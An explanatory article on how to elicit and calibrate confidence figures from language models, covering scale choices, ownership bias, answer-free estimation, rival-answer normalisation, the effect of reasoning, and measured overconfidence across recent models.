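
metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If 84% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which measures task performance in the same units, gives an efficiency that can be compared between easy and hard tasks. If d′ is 1.25 in this example, efficiency is 0.8. An efficiency of 1 means the confidence captures all the information that task performance reflects, and 0 means it captures none.

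| Model | Favourite figure (0–100) | Share of reports | Accuracy at that figure | Efficiency, 0–100 | Efficiency, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

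Every model improved, as did an older Llama model that Dai and Wang added as a check. The average over all seven rose from 0.76 to 0.82. GPT-5.2, the best of them, gained only 0.03, and its gain on MMLU stayed at 0.03 when the researchers sampled more randomly or changed the prompt's wording. Scales of 0–10 and 0–50 did about as well on average as 0–100, and 0–5 did worse than all three.

The calibration error also fell, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2. On MMLU, its error fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that held equal numbers of answers, so most of the apparent gain came from where the bins began and ended. Metacognitive efficiency does not use bins, but it depends on a cut-off, and the cut-offs in this study (90% and 95% of the scale) coincide with the figures the models give most often.

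Unusual ranges did harm. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69, because the models kept writing figures near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the replies fell clearly outside the range. So a prompt writer can't cure high figures by moving the ends of the scale. The 0–20 version costs nothing to try:

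> After your answer, write a whole number from 0 to 20 for how sure you are that it is correct. 0 means no confidence and 20 means complete certainty.

Dividing by 20 turns the number into a probability, so 17 becomes 85%. But the prompt never uses the word "probability", so this conversion needs testing on questions with known answers, to see whether about 85% of the answers rated 17 are correct.

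### Whose answer the model is rating

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. Chat software labels each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and placed each of the four options in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had just chosen it, and then in the user's part. In both cases they asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

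The six open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18.1 percentage points when the model wrote a percentage, 26.8 points when it chose a phrase, and 15.8 points with P(True), where confidence is measured by the probability of the word "true". The paper's headline figure of up to 26% refers to these averages. With phrases, the difference for Qwen3-30B reached 46 points.

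GPT-5.2 had a milder form of the same bias, with a difference of 11.2 points for percentages and 22.2 for phrases. This may seem odd, since assistants have a reputation for agreeing with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence that there were grounds for it.

The remedy is to put the answer in the user's message, preferably in a new conversation:

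> Here is a question and an answer to it. Question: [question]. Answer: [answer]. How likely is it that the answer is correct? Reply with a percentage only.

The prompt should not add "I think" or "my answer". In the experiment, the user's message contained the answer, but nobody claimed to believe it. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the position of the text may not account for the whole effect.

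With this change, the six models' average calibration error fell from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. These errors are very large because three of every four answers the models rated were wrong by design. For comparison, a rater that always writes 25% would have a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The models' percentages scored 0.547 when the answer appeared to be their own and 0.352 when it came from the user. Reframing removed more than half of the excess over the constant 25% rating, but the percentages still scored worse than that rating. Phrases did better, at 0.181, about as good as the constant rating.

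A test with forced wrong answers also differs from ordinary use, where a model rates the answer it prefers. On a version of MMLU without listed options, the difference in confidence was similar, at 16.5 points for percentages. It was 10.1 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on TruthfulQA. The bias is therefore fairly general, but reframing lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so it helps overconfident models and could harm others.

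This bias may also explain why a second message worked so poorly for GPT-3.5 in 2023, while a fresh chat helped GPT-4. Neither paper tested this directly.

### Asking before the answer

If a model trusts an answer because it has just given it, another option is to ask for the confidence before there is any answer to trust. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, call this answer-free confidence estimation, or AFCE. They borrowed the format from a psychology experiment in which people estimated their scores on a quiz. One prompt shows the model ten questions and asks only for an estimate:

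> Below are ten questions. Do not answer them. Estimate how many of them you could answer correctly, as a number from 0 to 10.

The model then gives its answers in response to a separate prompt. If the estimate is 6 out of 10, each answer in the set effectively has a confidence of 60%.

The researchers compared AFCE with a quiz prompt, which asked the model to answer ten questions and then estimate how many it had got right. On expert-level chemistry questions, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.485 when it gave a percentage for each answer, 0.306 with the quiz prompt and 0.161 with AFCE. So a good part of the improvement came from asking about a whole set of questions, and the rest from asking before the model answered. AFCE also had the lowest error of the three in expert-level physics and biology.

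On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% with the ordinary prompt, but only 31% of its answers were right. With AFCE, average confidence fell to 25% and accuracy was 36%. The paper gives a calibration error of 0.06 with AFCE, which can't be correct if those two figures are, because the error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy (0.11 here). AFCE still did far better than the ordinary prompt, but it made the model underconfident.

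AFCE did the same on easy questions. Llama 3 70B got 90% of the college biology questions right under both prompts, but its calibration error rose from 0.014 with the ordinary prompt to 0.171 with AFCE. Xu and colleagues do not know why the method corrects confidence well on hard questions but badly on easy ones.

The larger drawback is that the figure applies to a set of answers rather than to each one. With an estimate of 6 out of 10, the user can expect about four errors, which is enough to decide whether to use the model for a batch of questions but not which answers to check. Sets of five worked about as well as sets of ten, but the paper did not test single questions.

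### Comparing the answer with invented rivals

Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that when the answers appeared to be the model's own, the total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method. When the answers came from the user, it was still between 135% and 243%.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin turn this kind of contradiction into a correction, which they call DINCO ("distractor-normalized coherence"). They argue that a model that knows little about a subject is suggestible, so it rates a claim as more likely just because the claim appears in the prompt. In their example, a model that doesn't know when Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

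The method first has the model produce an answer and several rival answers. It then asks for a confidence in each one separately, so that the model can't make the figures add up by simple arithmetic. If c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and c₁, c₂ and so on are the confidences in the rivals:

normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Suppose the model gives 60% to its answer, 1980, but also 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1975. The total is 1.5, so the confidence in 1980 becomes 0.60 / 1.5 = 40%. When a question is easy for the model, the alternatives get almost no confidence. If Canberra has 95% and Sydney and Melbourne have 2% each, the total is 0.99, so the formula divides by 1 and the figure stays at 95%.

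The weights w₁, w₂ and so on lie between 0 and 1 and account for rivals that overlap with the answer or with each other. "Born in the 1980s" does not contradict "born in 1980", so it should not count against it, and two versions of the same rival should not count twice. A small separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, sets the weights. In a test with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.240 with no correction, 0.358 with normalisation but no weights, and 0.171 with both.

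In the last step, the model answers the question five more times, and DINCO averages the normalised confidence with the share of samples that match the original answer. If the model answers 1980 in only one of the five samples, the final figure is (40% + 20%) / 2 = 30%, half the 60% the model first gave.

On SimpleQA, agreement among ten samples gave GPT-4.1 a calibration error of 0.220 and an AUROC of 0.750. DINCO, with five samples and five rival answers, gave 0.089 and 0.786. In the test with Qwen3-8B, DINCO was still ahead when plain sampling used 100 samples.

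These results require access to token probabilities. A version that uses only written text can start from a prompt such as this one:

> List five different answers to this question that someone might believe to be correct. Give only the answers.

The user then asks about each answer in a new conversation, using the wording from the test of ownership bias. For GPT-4.1, the text-only version had a calibration error of 0.161, better than plain sampling, but its AUROC was only 0.605, well below sampling's 0.750. Someone who can see only text and wants to find the doubtful answers would therefore do better to ask the same question ten times and count how often each answer appears.

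DINCO also fails when a model has firmly learned a misconception, and no prompt can fix this. The model will give the misconception a high figure and the rivals low ones, so the total will be close to 1 and the wrong answer will keep its high confidence.

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among five sampled answers from GPT-3.5 had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for the percentage it wrote with a single answer. Asking for several guesses in one reply reached 0.652. They recommended combining the two methods by sending the several-guesses prompt more than once and merging the lists. One way to merge them uses only the order of the guesses, because a model may rank its guesses better than it can put numbers on them. For GPT-4, this cut the average calibration error from 0.120 with agreement alone to 0.069, but AUROC hardly changed.

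### How far rewording alone moves the figure

All of these methods change the model's task, but trivial changes in wording, such as "how sure are you" in place of "how confident are you", might also move the figure. Xia and colleagues, whose simulation showed that confidence can be well calibrated without depending on the answer, also tested the effect of wording on real models. They applied ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence and P(True), to 11 models and four sets of questions.

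They looked at cases in which several versions of a prompt led to answers with the same meaning, and measured how much the confidence varied:

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of the confidence across prompts

If three versions of a prompt produce 80%, 85% and 90% for the same answer, the standard deviation is about 4 points, and robustness for that question is about 0.96. Most of the ten methods had high robustness, so rewording alone usually changed the confidence figure only slightly.

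Robustness alone is not very reassuring, because a model that writes 95% after every answer is perfectly robust. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, the extent to which confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. Most methods did poorly on this measure. Their confidence figures stayed steady when only the wording changed, as they should, but also stayed fairly steady when the model gave a different answer to the same question.

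Small changes to the instructions had small effects in other experiments too. On MMLU, Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, and its metacognitive efficiency fell from 0.94 to 0.93. When they reversed the scale, so that the low end meant certainty, it fell to 0.91. So there is little to gain from polishing the sentence that asks for the figure or telling the model to be well calibrated.

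Roles that imply knowledge or ignorance are an exception. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to answer as an expert in the subject or as a layman. All three gave higher confidence estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, while their accuracy stayed roughly the same. Opening lines such as "You are a leading expert in chemistry", which many stored prompts contain, are best left out of any prompt that asks for confidence.

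### Choosing a method

For a single question, the simplest reasonable choice is to request a short answer and a confidence figure from 0 to 20 in the same reply. If the figures still cluster near the top of the scale, the user can ask for several guesses or move the answer to a new conversation. Both steps lower the figures, so they are worth testing separately before combining them. When an error would have serious consequences, it is better to use extra calls for repeated samples than for further work on the wording. The user can also ask the model to reason before it gives the figure, which has its own effects.

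The benefits in the table come from different models and questions, so their sizes are not comparable from row to row.

| Method | Calls | Measured benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage in the same reply | 1 | Tian and colleagues: error of 0.234 on SciQ for GPT-3.5, against 0.340 with a second message | Figures bunch between 80% and 100% |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 1 | Tian and colleagues: GPT-4's error on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056 | Lowers figures in general and does little to separate right from wrong |
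| Phrase instead of a number | 1 | Tian and colleagues: GPT-4's error on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.148 | Someone must assign values to the phrases, and results vary by model |
| Scale of 0–20 | 1 | Dai and Wang: average efficiency rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and GPT-5.2's from 0.92 to 0.95 | Small gain for the best model |
| Answer placed in the user's message | 2 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues: percentages fell by 18.1 points on average, and by 11.2 for GPT-5.2 | Also lowers confidence in right answers |
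| Estimate before answering (AFCE) | 2 per set of ten questions | Xu and colleagues: GPT-4o's error on expert chemistry fell from 0.485 to 0.161 | One figure for the whole set, and too low on easy questions |
| Agreement among samples | 5 | Xiong and colleagues: AUROC of 0.730 for GPT-3.5, against 0.564 for a single percentage | Cost, and a model can repeat the same mistake |
| Rival answers plus samples (DINCO) | 10 or more | Wang and Stengel-Eskin: error of 0.089 on SimpleQA for GPT-4.1, against 0.220 for samples alone | Works best with token probabilities and needs a second model to weight the rivals |

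## Whether to let the model reason first

Models should usually reason before answering short factual questions. Reasoning usually makes their stated confidence better calibrated and often helps them recall the fact. But very long reasoning is rarely much better than a moderate amount, and it can lead a model to answer questions it should decline.

Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a reasoning trace can change both the answer and the confidence. It also doesn't have to make the visible reply longer. For example, a model asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500 can write 300 words about Solon, Cleisthenes and Pericles in its trace and then return only "Cleisthenes".

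### Reasoning and the confidence figure

The main evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary assistants built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two with short factual questions (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) and four with hard multiple-choice questions. The prompt told each model to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then to choose one of ten phrases, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

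The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The tables give identical results for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on all six sets, so one model's results are probably a copying error. Even without those two models, the pattern is clear on the factual sets, and it does not depend on higher accuracy. On NonambigQA, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary one (57% against 64%), but its calibration error was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643).

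The benefit of reasoning depends partly on how the model is asked to state its confidence. When the researchers asked for a bare probability instead of a phrase, reasoning still raised AUROC for all four pairs of models they compared, by 0.05 to 0.15. But on NonambigQA, reasoning did not lower the calibration error for three of the four pairs, and for GLM-4 the error rose from 0.217 to 0.306. So reasoning helped these models rank their answers by how likely they were to be correct, even when the stated probabilities were far too high.

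To see how confidence changed during reasoning, Yoon and colleagues cut the traces off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of their length, and made the model give its answer and confidence at each one. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily better calibrated as the trace went on, while their accuracy stayed fairly stable. The ordinary models showed no steady improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning. In the Athenian example, the answer was "Cleisthenes" at every point. Confidence rose when his creation of the council came up in the trace, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out.

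The researchers then edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it answer again from the edited versions:

| Trace the model received | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No such passage, and no "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
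| No such passage, and no alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the trace made calibration about as poor as having no trace. This is not very surprising, because the edited trace kept only the passages that supported the final answer, which gave the model little basis for lowering its confidence. Still, the result suggests that considering other answers matters more for calibration than reflecting on confidence, which made only a small difference.

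Ordinary models can also benefit from reasoning first. Yoon and colleagues gave three of them sample reasoning traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, three traces each, and asked them to reason in the same way. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and the other two models' errors fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on each factual dataset. The starting figures come from prompts that asked for confidence in a second message. When one message asked for both the answer and the confidence, GLM-4's error was 0.084, so its gain over that simpler prompt was only 0.055.

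Reasoning first does not eliminate overconfidence. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely stated confidence below 55%. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.178 on one group of factual questions and 0.542 on another before retraining.

### Larger reasoning budgets

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The researchers varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is the number of tokens it may spend on its trace, from 0 to 24,576. They asked the model to predict the hidden confidence labels of 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The labels are low, medium, high or very high, depending on the evidence and on how far experts agree. The researchers scored them from 0 to 3.

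On the climate statements, the model was overconfident by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to a peak of 45.0% with a small budget, a gain of only ten statements, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum.

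This experiment uses "overconfidence" in a different sense. The model counts as overconfident if it predicts "high" where the experts wrote "medium", however unsure it is of that prediction, and it never estimates how likely its own answer is to be right. The task also differs, because a model reasoning about the council of 500 can find a fact that settles the question, whereas one reasoning about a climate statement may mostly find more reasons to believe it.

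The two studies agree more closely on extra reasoning, which did not reliably help in either. Yoon and colleagues made their models reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of the reasoning trace, but calibration did not reliably improve. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as health statistics and to give ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Across the models, more reasoning effort had no consistent effect on the quality of the estimates. No combination of model and effort produced ranges that contained the true value more than 44% of the time.

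Lacombe and colleagues recommend web search over longer reasoning, because search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy to 88.3%. But the climate reports print each label directly after its statement, so the model may have found the answer online.

### Recalling a fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning often lets models answer factual questions they would otherwise get wrong. It is not obvious why, since the answer to a question such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis) does not follow from anything else. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. All the prompts asked for the answer alone, so the replies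 were short even when the models reasoned at length.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, but only 11–12% with it. Reasoning helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reversed the order of the original text. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

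Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated how this works by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the trace contains. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model answered 26.2% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The benefit of this filler peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

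The other part comes from related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. But false related facts may lead to a wrong answer. On the hard questions, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts in the trace were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of that gap arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

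### Answering when it should decline

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, give a less favourable picture, because they also counted how often models declined to answer. Their usual prompt told the model to answer only if it was sure, and otherwise to write "I don't know". The table shows the results on 800 SimpleQA questions when they turned on a modest amount of reasoning. The last column is calculated from the others.

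| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 4.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 3.4% | 33.1% | 63.5% | 9% |

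Reasoning made GPT-5 much more reliable. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions, but its answers were hardly more likely to be right, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Qwen3-14B probably lacked most of the facts, and reasoning mainly made it decline more often.

Increasing reasoning effort further rarely improved accuracy in the 14 models tested. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one of its traces, the model invented details that supported a wrong year, and its guess went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005".

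Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more reasoning cannot always help. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and let I be the amount of information that the trained model contains about which one is right. However long the model reasons without outside sources:

P(not giving the right answer) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

If a model learned nothing about someone's birthday, I is 0 and m is 365, so it will fail at least 88% of the time. (A pure guess fails 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.) Reasoning can retrieve a stored fact, as Calderon and colleagues found, but it cannot supply a missing one. If the model keeps reasoning when the fact is missing, it may produce a guess that looks like a recalled fact.

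Training a model to reason can also make it worse at declining questions that have no answer. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. Many of the questions were school maths problems with a necessary number removed. The reasoning models were worse at declining, relative to how well they answered answerable questions. They typically identified the gap within the first quarter of the trace but continued reasoning. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly found models expressing doubts in the trace and then giving a definite answer. A system prompt that described when not to answer helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

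### Reasoning, then the answer, then the confidence

A confidence figure means different things at different points in a reply. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two probabilities:

confidence before reasoning = P(right | question)

confidence at the end = P(right | question, trace, answer)

Confidence stated before reasoning estimates how often the model would get the question right over many attempts, while confidence stated afterwards estimates how likely the answer it actually gave is to be right. If a model gets a question right in six attempts out of ten, the ideal figure before reasoning is 60%. After reasoning, the figure should be higher for a right answer and lower for a wrong one, as far as the trace shows which it is. The early figure can help a user decide whether to send a question to a more expensive model, but the later one is better for deciding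 whether to trust an answer.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared asking for confidence before and after the answer in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. Confidence given after answering was generally better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement was largest in maths and small for factual recall. Xu and colleagues' good results with asking first are compatible with this, because they asked for one estimate covering ten questions, while Kale asked about each question separately.

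The best default order is therefore reasoning, answer, confidence.

### A prompt that keeps the reasoning out of the reply

For a model with built-in reasoning, the user can turn reasoning on in the settings and limit only the visible reply:

> Before you reply, work through the question and consider at least one other answer that could be right. Then write two lines and nothing else.
>
> Answer: [the shortest complete answer, or "I don't know"]
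>
> Confidence: [almost certain (90–100%), very likely (75–90%), likely (60–75%), about even (40–60%) or unlikely (below 40%)]

The five ranges are a shorter version of the ten that Yoon and colleagues used, with finer steps near the top, where most of the models' answers fall. A program can convert each phrase to the middle of its range. The 0–20 scale might also avoid the problems of a bare percentage, but Yoon and colleagues did not test it.

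Asking a model to work through the question may help even if it already reasons. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" raised gpt-oss-20b's recall score by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on another factual dataset, but did not help on maths.

A model without built-in reasoning has to write its working in the reply, so the instruction "two lines and nothing else" would prevent it from reasoning. The prompt should instead ask for the working first and the two lines at the end. Software can then hide everything before "Answer:". In an ordinary chat window, the working stays visible and may affect how much the user trusts the answer.

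A low or medium reasoning setting is a sensible starting point. The reasoning budget should still be large enough for the model to finish. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro each gained more than six points of accuracy on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048. If a model still fails to recall a fact at a moderate setting, a search tool is a better next step than a larger budget. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved its wrong answers. Without the tool, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten points.

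## How far the stated figures can be believed

Models usually state more confidence than their accuracy supports, but how much more varies widely. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They had preregistered their planned analyses, so they could not easily pick out striking results afterwards. Averaging their published tables over all the questions gives 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, so the nine-point gap is more reliable than either figure.

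Taking nine points off every figure would not solve the problem, because the gap depends on the questions. The table averages the results for each of the six question sets over all 11 models:

| Question set | Task | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from law school admission tests | 86 | 84% | 59% | 25 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | 17 |
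| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing ages at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | 7 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The models were underconfident on the two sets they found easiest and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier.

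How far a model's stated confidence can be believed depends on how hard the questions are for that model. Four of the models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, solved at least 95% of the logic puzzles, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved only 37% of the same puzzles, 59 points less than the first group, but their average confidence was 78%, only 16 points lower.

The HaluEval result may exaggerate the problem. The prompt told each model that it had given the supplied answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. The models also differed widely on this set. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in the answers was 96%, while o3's was 54%, close to the 52% that were correct.

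### Changing only the difficulty

Logic puzzles differ from reading questions in many ways besides difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which the task stays the same and only its difficulty changes:

1. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached, for example a man who has lived at least 25 years.
2. The model guesses how old he will be when he dies.
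3. It states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.
4. The researchers work out the actual probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables.

The life tables give the chance qᵢ that a person of a given sex who reaches age i will die at that age. Let Sᵢ be the chance that the person in the question lives to age i. If the model guesses age k, and the allowed radius is r years, then:

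actual probability = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Suppose a man has reached 98, the model guesses 99 and the radius is one year. The guess is right if he dies at 98, 99 or 100. If the chance of dying were 30% at each of those ages, the probability of a right guess would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.70² × 0.30, or about 66%. A model that stated 90% would be overconfident by 24 points. Most tests need many answers to reveal such an error, but LifeEval can check a single stated probability.

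The models' age guesses were nearly as good as possible. Ideal guesses would have fallen within the radius 56.8% of the time on average, and every model except the smallest reached at least 53%. The errors were mostly in the stated confidence, which rose too little as the radius grew. With a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, but the actual probability was 92.0%.

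The five reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models. Their average calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and their confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3, the weakest chat model on this measure, gave about the same confidence (around 80%) whatever the radius, so its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each point of added difficulty.

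Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having memorized the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used a language model to search the replies for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3. It almost never found such evidence in replies from the two Claude Sonnet models, whose errors of 0.040 and 0.063 were closer to GPT-4o's 0.085. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only replies with no sign of the tables.

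On the science questions, which are closer to what most people ask, both groups had an average calibration error of about 0.065. The chat models also reasoned briefly before answering, which may have narrowed the difference.

### Newer models

Those models all date from 2025 or earlier. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models that were current in September 2026. One of his tests had 34 questions about charts and tables, each in three versions:

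| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |

Four of the six models were underconfident, as the hard-easy effect would predict for an easy test. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here. On a harder test, which required linking facts from two to five financial documents, it still stated about 98% confidence but was right only 83% of the time, even when the folder contained only the relevant files. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under the same conditions. So GPT-5.6 Sol did well on the charts because that test was easy enough for its accuracy to match the confidence it usually states.

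The second test had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times. An audit of the automatic grader found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on the grader. Both tests gave the models the evidence, so they measure confidence in answers drawn from reading rather than from recall.

The largest gap between forecast and actual success in a recent model comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it believed it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give each a probability before attempting it. The researchers excluded 13 entries, mostly because they were already solved or incorrectly stated. The model's average forecast for the other 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine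 (10.3%).

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by writing 50% every time. Its forecasts still helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. But there were only nine successes, and several relied on the same argument.

A choice in the design probably widened the gap. If a model's estimates contain errors, a list of the problems it considers most promising will include many whose chances it has overestimated. It also made its forecasts before trying the problems. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol for its confidence while it was writing proofs for 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, which the benchmark had chosen. Depending on the reasoning setting, 12% to 18% of the proofs passed, and the calibration error was between 4 and 12 points.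 (This version of the error squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root.)

Overconfidence on very hard tasks is therefore not inevitable, though a low error is easy to achieve when almost every attempt fails. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of about 2 points on the same benchmark, but only about 2% of its proofs passed, so stating near-zero confidence for every proof would have done equally well.

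### Training that favours confident replies

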